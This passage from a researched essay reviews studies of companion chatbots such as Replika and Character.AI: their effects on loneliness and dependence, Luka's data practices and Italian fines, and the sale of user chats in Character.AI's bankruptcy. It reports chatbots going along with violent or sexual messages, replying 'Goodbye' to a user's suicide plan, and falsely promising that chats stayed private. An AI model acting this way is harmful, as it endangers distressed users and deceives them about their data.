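Astrid Weiss told Futurism in 2018 that there were no studies of long relationships between people and AI. The most useful missing study was one that compared people who were given a companion chatbot with people who were not. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran one with Replika, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both tasks involved typing words into an app alone, which made the games a fair comparison. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

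The Replika and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, an 18-question measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. They also gave similar answers about whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The one significant difference was in how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. Chatting with a bot may have made people want company more, or the games may have distracted people from wanting it.

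In the Replika group, people who saw the bot as more humanlike were also more likely to believe it had improved their relationships. By day 21 the correlation was 0.71 (1 is the maximum). But these people did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about social health. Stories like Leticia Stoc's and Cat Peterson's are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since people can sincerely believe a bot has given them social benefits that a questionnaire doesn't detect.

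The trial can't rule out small effects. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The required chats added up to little more than three hours over three weeks, a total Kaitelyn Roepke would have reached in two days. The participants were paid and had not sought out a companion. Most importantly, the researchers asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, a sensible precaution that removed much of the confiding reporters had described in 2018.

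Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the word games. The word games were more habit-forming, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion chatbot forms a habit of using it. It is weaker evidence about emotional dependence, because a person can play Wordle every morning and not be upset when it disappears.

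Another randomized study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), measured emotional dependence directly, along with loneliness, time spent with other people and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano cite it as evidence that people can become attached or addicted to chatbots. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

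### Benefit and distress in the same people

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They then interviewed 15 people from each group.

A survey asked Replika and ChatGPT users to rate how much love they felt for their chatbot from 0 to 10. Replika users averaged 6.6 and ChatGPT users 2.4. The two groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally, but Replika users trusted theirs much more for emotional support. Replika users also scored higher for depression over the previous week, 4.2 versus 3.1. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether Replika made people depressed or depressed people chose Replika. Replika users also had lower incomes and less education, which could account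 for some of the gap. None of the survey's scales measured dependence.

The interviews are more informative about how benefit and harm combine. All 15 Replika users reported benefits to their mental health, and three also described disturbing roleplay. A 40-year-old woman said her Replika had suddenly turned to sexualized violence and that she couldn't steer it away. She had nightmares for several days. She blamed the programming and the app around her Replika, not the Replika itself. Such loyalty could keep someone using a chatbot that harms them, though one bad episode is not enough to call her dependent.

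Another woman had rarely left home because of a visible disability. She and her Replika wrote a plan for her to text it if she needed help outside, and she began going out more. Kuyda had hoped for this kind of result in 2018. The woman also felt that she had ethical obligations to her Replika and regularly backed up its chats.

The case of a 43-year-old divorced father is harder to classify. He stopped looking for human partners as soon as he started using Replika, because it gave him what he needed "without the hassle". He described this as a benefit, but Thomas Arnold of Tufts, who suspected in 2018 that people might want chatbots because they pose no challenges, could reasonably have called it a harm. More data would not settle whether a contented person has lost something by giving up on human partners. Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer a human relationship if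 circumstances allowed.

Replika users also reported more shame than ChatGPT users, at 7.2 compared with 5.6 out of 10. People confided in these bots partly to avoid judgment, but also hid their use of them for fear of being judged. One 45-year-old man would not tell his family or friends about his Replika because "they would think I am crazy".

About a third of the interviewed ChatGPT users also confided in their chatbot or used it as a counselor. They included a man who had just moved to a new city and a father whose son had a chronic illness. By 2025, some people were using one program as both an assistant and a companion, two roles Pardes had distinguished.

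These interviews can show that benefit and distress occur together, but not how often. Manoli and colleagues recruited current heavy users, many through each chatbot's online fan groups, so the sample left out people who had quit in disgust or lost interest.

### How chatbots answer a user's mood

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied conversations directly rather than through interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell. They gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of chats with Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps, which users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used one program to extract the text and another to score each message for eight emotions.

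The chatbots partly copied their users' moods, and copied joy much more than anger. A one-point rise in the joy of a user's message went with a 0.33-point rise in the joy of the reply, compared with 0.11 points for anger. Overall, the bots expressed more joy and less anger than their users. Richard Yonck's 2018 warning about bots that copy their users therefore has some support, because angrier messages tended to get angrier replies.

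A moderation tool flagged extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content in about 27% of the conversations. Users usually sent the first such message, and the bots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent ones. The bots refused or deflected in fewer than 10% of their replies to those messages. In one exchange, a user wrote that they planned to attempt suicide that night, and the chatbot answered, "Goodbye." Luka's fixed crisis responses from 2018 were crude, but they were meant to prevent replies like this.

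The percentages are poor estimates of ordinary use. People post screenshots because they find them funny or shocking, and the typical screenshot contained only five turns. Chu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the replies into types, and the model's labels matched human judgment in only 61% of the cases they checked. The finding that bots follow a user's mood is better supported because several different analyses showed it, but it also comes from conversations that people chose to share.

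### What earlier studies of Replika had found

In 2020, Ta and colleagues published an early study of the kinds of support people said they received from Replika, such as companionship. They used 1,854 app reviews and written answers from 66 users. Like the 2018 press interviews, these accounts can't show how many users the app helps.

Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This is better evidence than the anonymous messages Kuyda passed on to reporters in 2017, because the students told researchers directly. But the reports are still the students' own accounts of what stopped the thoughts. The survey also had no comparison group and could not include users who had died by suicide.

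Laestadius and colleagues gave the clearest early account of harm in 2022. They studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit about their mental health, using grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. Dependent users often felt that the bot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. The woman who backed up her Replika's chats felt something similar, although in her case it came with real improvement. The posts can't show how common such dependence is.

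Later research also found people who both benefited and suffered. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a classification of companion chatbot users by Liu and colleagues that includes "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would miss either the benefit or the harm.

### When Luka changed the bot

In February 2023 Luka suddenly removed erotic roleplay from Replika. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), users described grief comparable to that of losing a human partner, and moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines. The backlash helped persuade Luka to restore the feature for existing users.

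This is strong evidence that some users were dependent, because the distress followed a specific change. It doesn't show how many were, because the most upset users had the most reason to post, and the hotlines are evidence of what the moderators feared, not of how many people were in danger. Some of the anger probably came from customers who had lost something they paid for, since romantic features had been behind a paywall since 2020. But some users described the loss as a bereavement, which is unusual for a cancelled feature.

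The episode also showed that users had less control over the bot than Luka did. Several people whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed valued being able to switch the bot off or erase part of its memory, which they couldn't do with a person. Laestadius and colleagues had already found users reporting loss after company decisions and technical changes, so the risk was known before 2023. It isn't limited to companion apps. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

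Luka says Replika should complement human relationships, not replace them. It also says it completely rebuilt Replika in 2026, with video calls and a new memory system. The studies described here all concern older versions.

### What Luka collects

Nathan Mehta complained that Pardes had ignored the security of personal data, an issue that later drew years of official attention. On 2 February 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered a block on Replika. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, the Garante had opened its investigation on its own initiative after press reports about the app. The order came in the same month as the removal of erotic roleplay, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

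On 10 April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. Its May 2025 statement on the fine lists three main failings as of the day of the block. Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no way of checking users' ages although it said that minors were excluded. Luka must have known that teenagers liked the app, because its own engineers had earlier counted them among its users. The Garante found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its language model. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine.

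The decision concerns compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which began to apply four months after Pardes's article. The Garante did not find that Luka had sold or leaked anyone's conversations, and its findings do not show whether the app made people dependent. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) and two other groups filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, alleging that Luka used deceptive marketing and design aimed at vulnerable people. These allegations remain unproven.

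Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed Replika in February 2024 and gave it a privacy warning label. It concluded that Luka was sharing data about users' behavior with advertisers, and possibly selling it, and that the app's security fell below Mozilla's minimum standards. Mozilla's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* reported similar concerns about other companies' chatbots, with little or no information available about how they worked, including what data had trained them and whether users could opt out.

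Replika's *Privacy Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, is much more specific:

| Material | What Luka says it does with it |
|---|---|
| Text messages | keeps them for 24 months while the account is open |
| Photos, videos and voice messages | keeps them for 12 months, unless the user saves them to the profile, diary or memories |
| Memories and diary | keeps them as long as the account exists, then deletes them within 60 days |
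| Parts of conversations | sends them to outside AI companies to generate replies, after removing identifying details |
| Device details, app activity and purchases | shares them with Meta, Google and the measurement company AppsFlyer, subject to consent or opt-out rules |

The policy now gives a legal basis for each use of data. The old one listed several possible bases without specifying which applied to each use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Luka also promises never to use conversations for advertising or share them with advertisers. But it acknowledges that it "sells" other personal data, as California law defines the term, which confirms part of what Mozilla suspected. Outside Europe and Brazil, the shared data includes a scrambled email address that advertisers can match to their own accounts. Meta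 or Google could therefore learn that a particular person pays for an AI companion without seeing any of their conversations.

Luka also tells users not to share information about their health, sex life, religion or politics. If users share it anyway after seeing the notice, the policy treats this as explicit consent where the law requires such consent. The instruction is very hard to follow in an app that offers emotional support. Roepke would have broken it by mentioning that she prayed, and Brooke Lim by answering truthfully about her illness.

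The policy also allows human review of messages, where necessary, when automated systems detect a risk of serious harm. Replika's users may feel the same relief as the people who believed nobody was listening to their talks with Ellie, but a person may read what users write when they are most distressed.

### Confided material in a bankruptcy

A company that makes promises in a privacy policy can later fail. For example, the maker of Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

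Consumer groups had earlier tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, and it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the quotation from a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. The promise was false from the start because the company stored the conversations. By November it was offering them for sale or license along with its models and training data.

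The states and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. The company replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The states had also set nine conditions for handling user data, and Rijo found none of them in the company's 48-page sale form (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The court could still add such terms when it rules on the sale.

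On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million and the platform's user accounts at 21 million. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

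In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling to a data buyer. It says it is transferring the chats so that people can keep using their accounts, which benefits anyone attached to a character. Deleting everything would protect users' secrets but end their relationships, much as Luka's 2023 change did for some Replika users. Users could avoid both outcomes if the company let each one choose before the transfer.

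The company also says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer, but the account of a child who successfully posed as an adult could still be transferred. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's maker €158,000 and criticized its age checks, among other things.

Luka's policy allows it to share Replika users' information with a buyer of the business, including in a bankruptcy. For an open account, that could include two years of text messages and everything the user has saved to the app's memories and diary.
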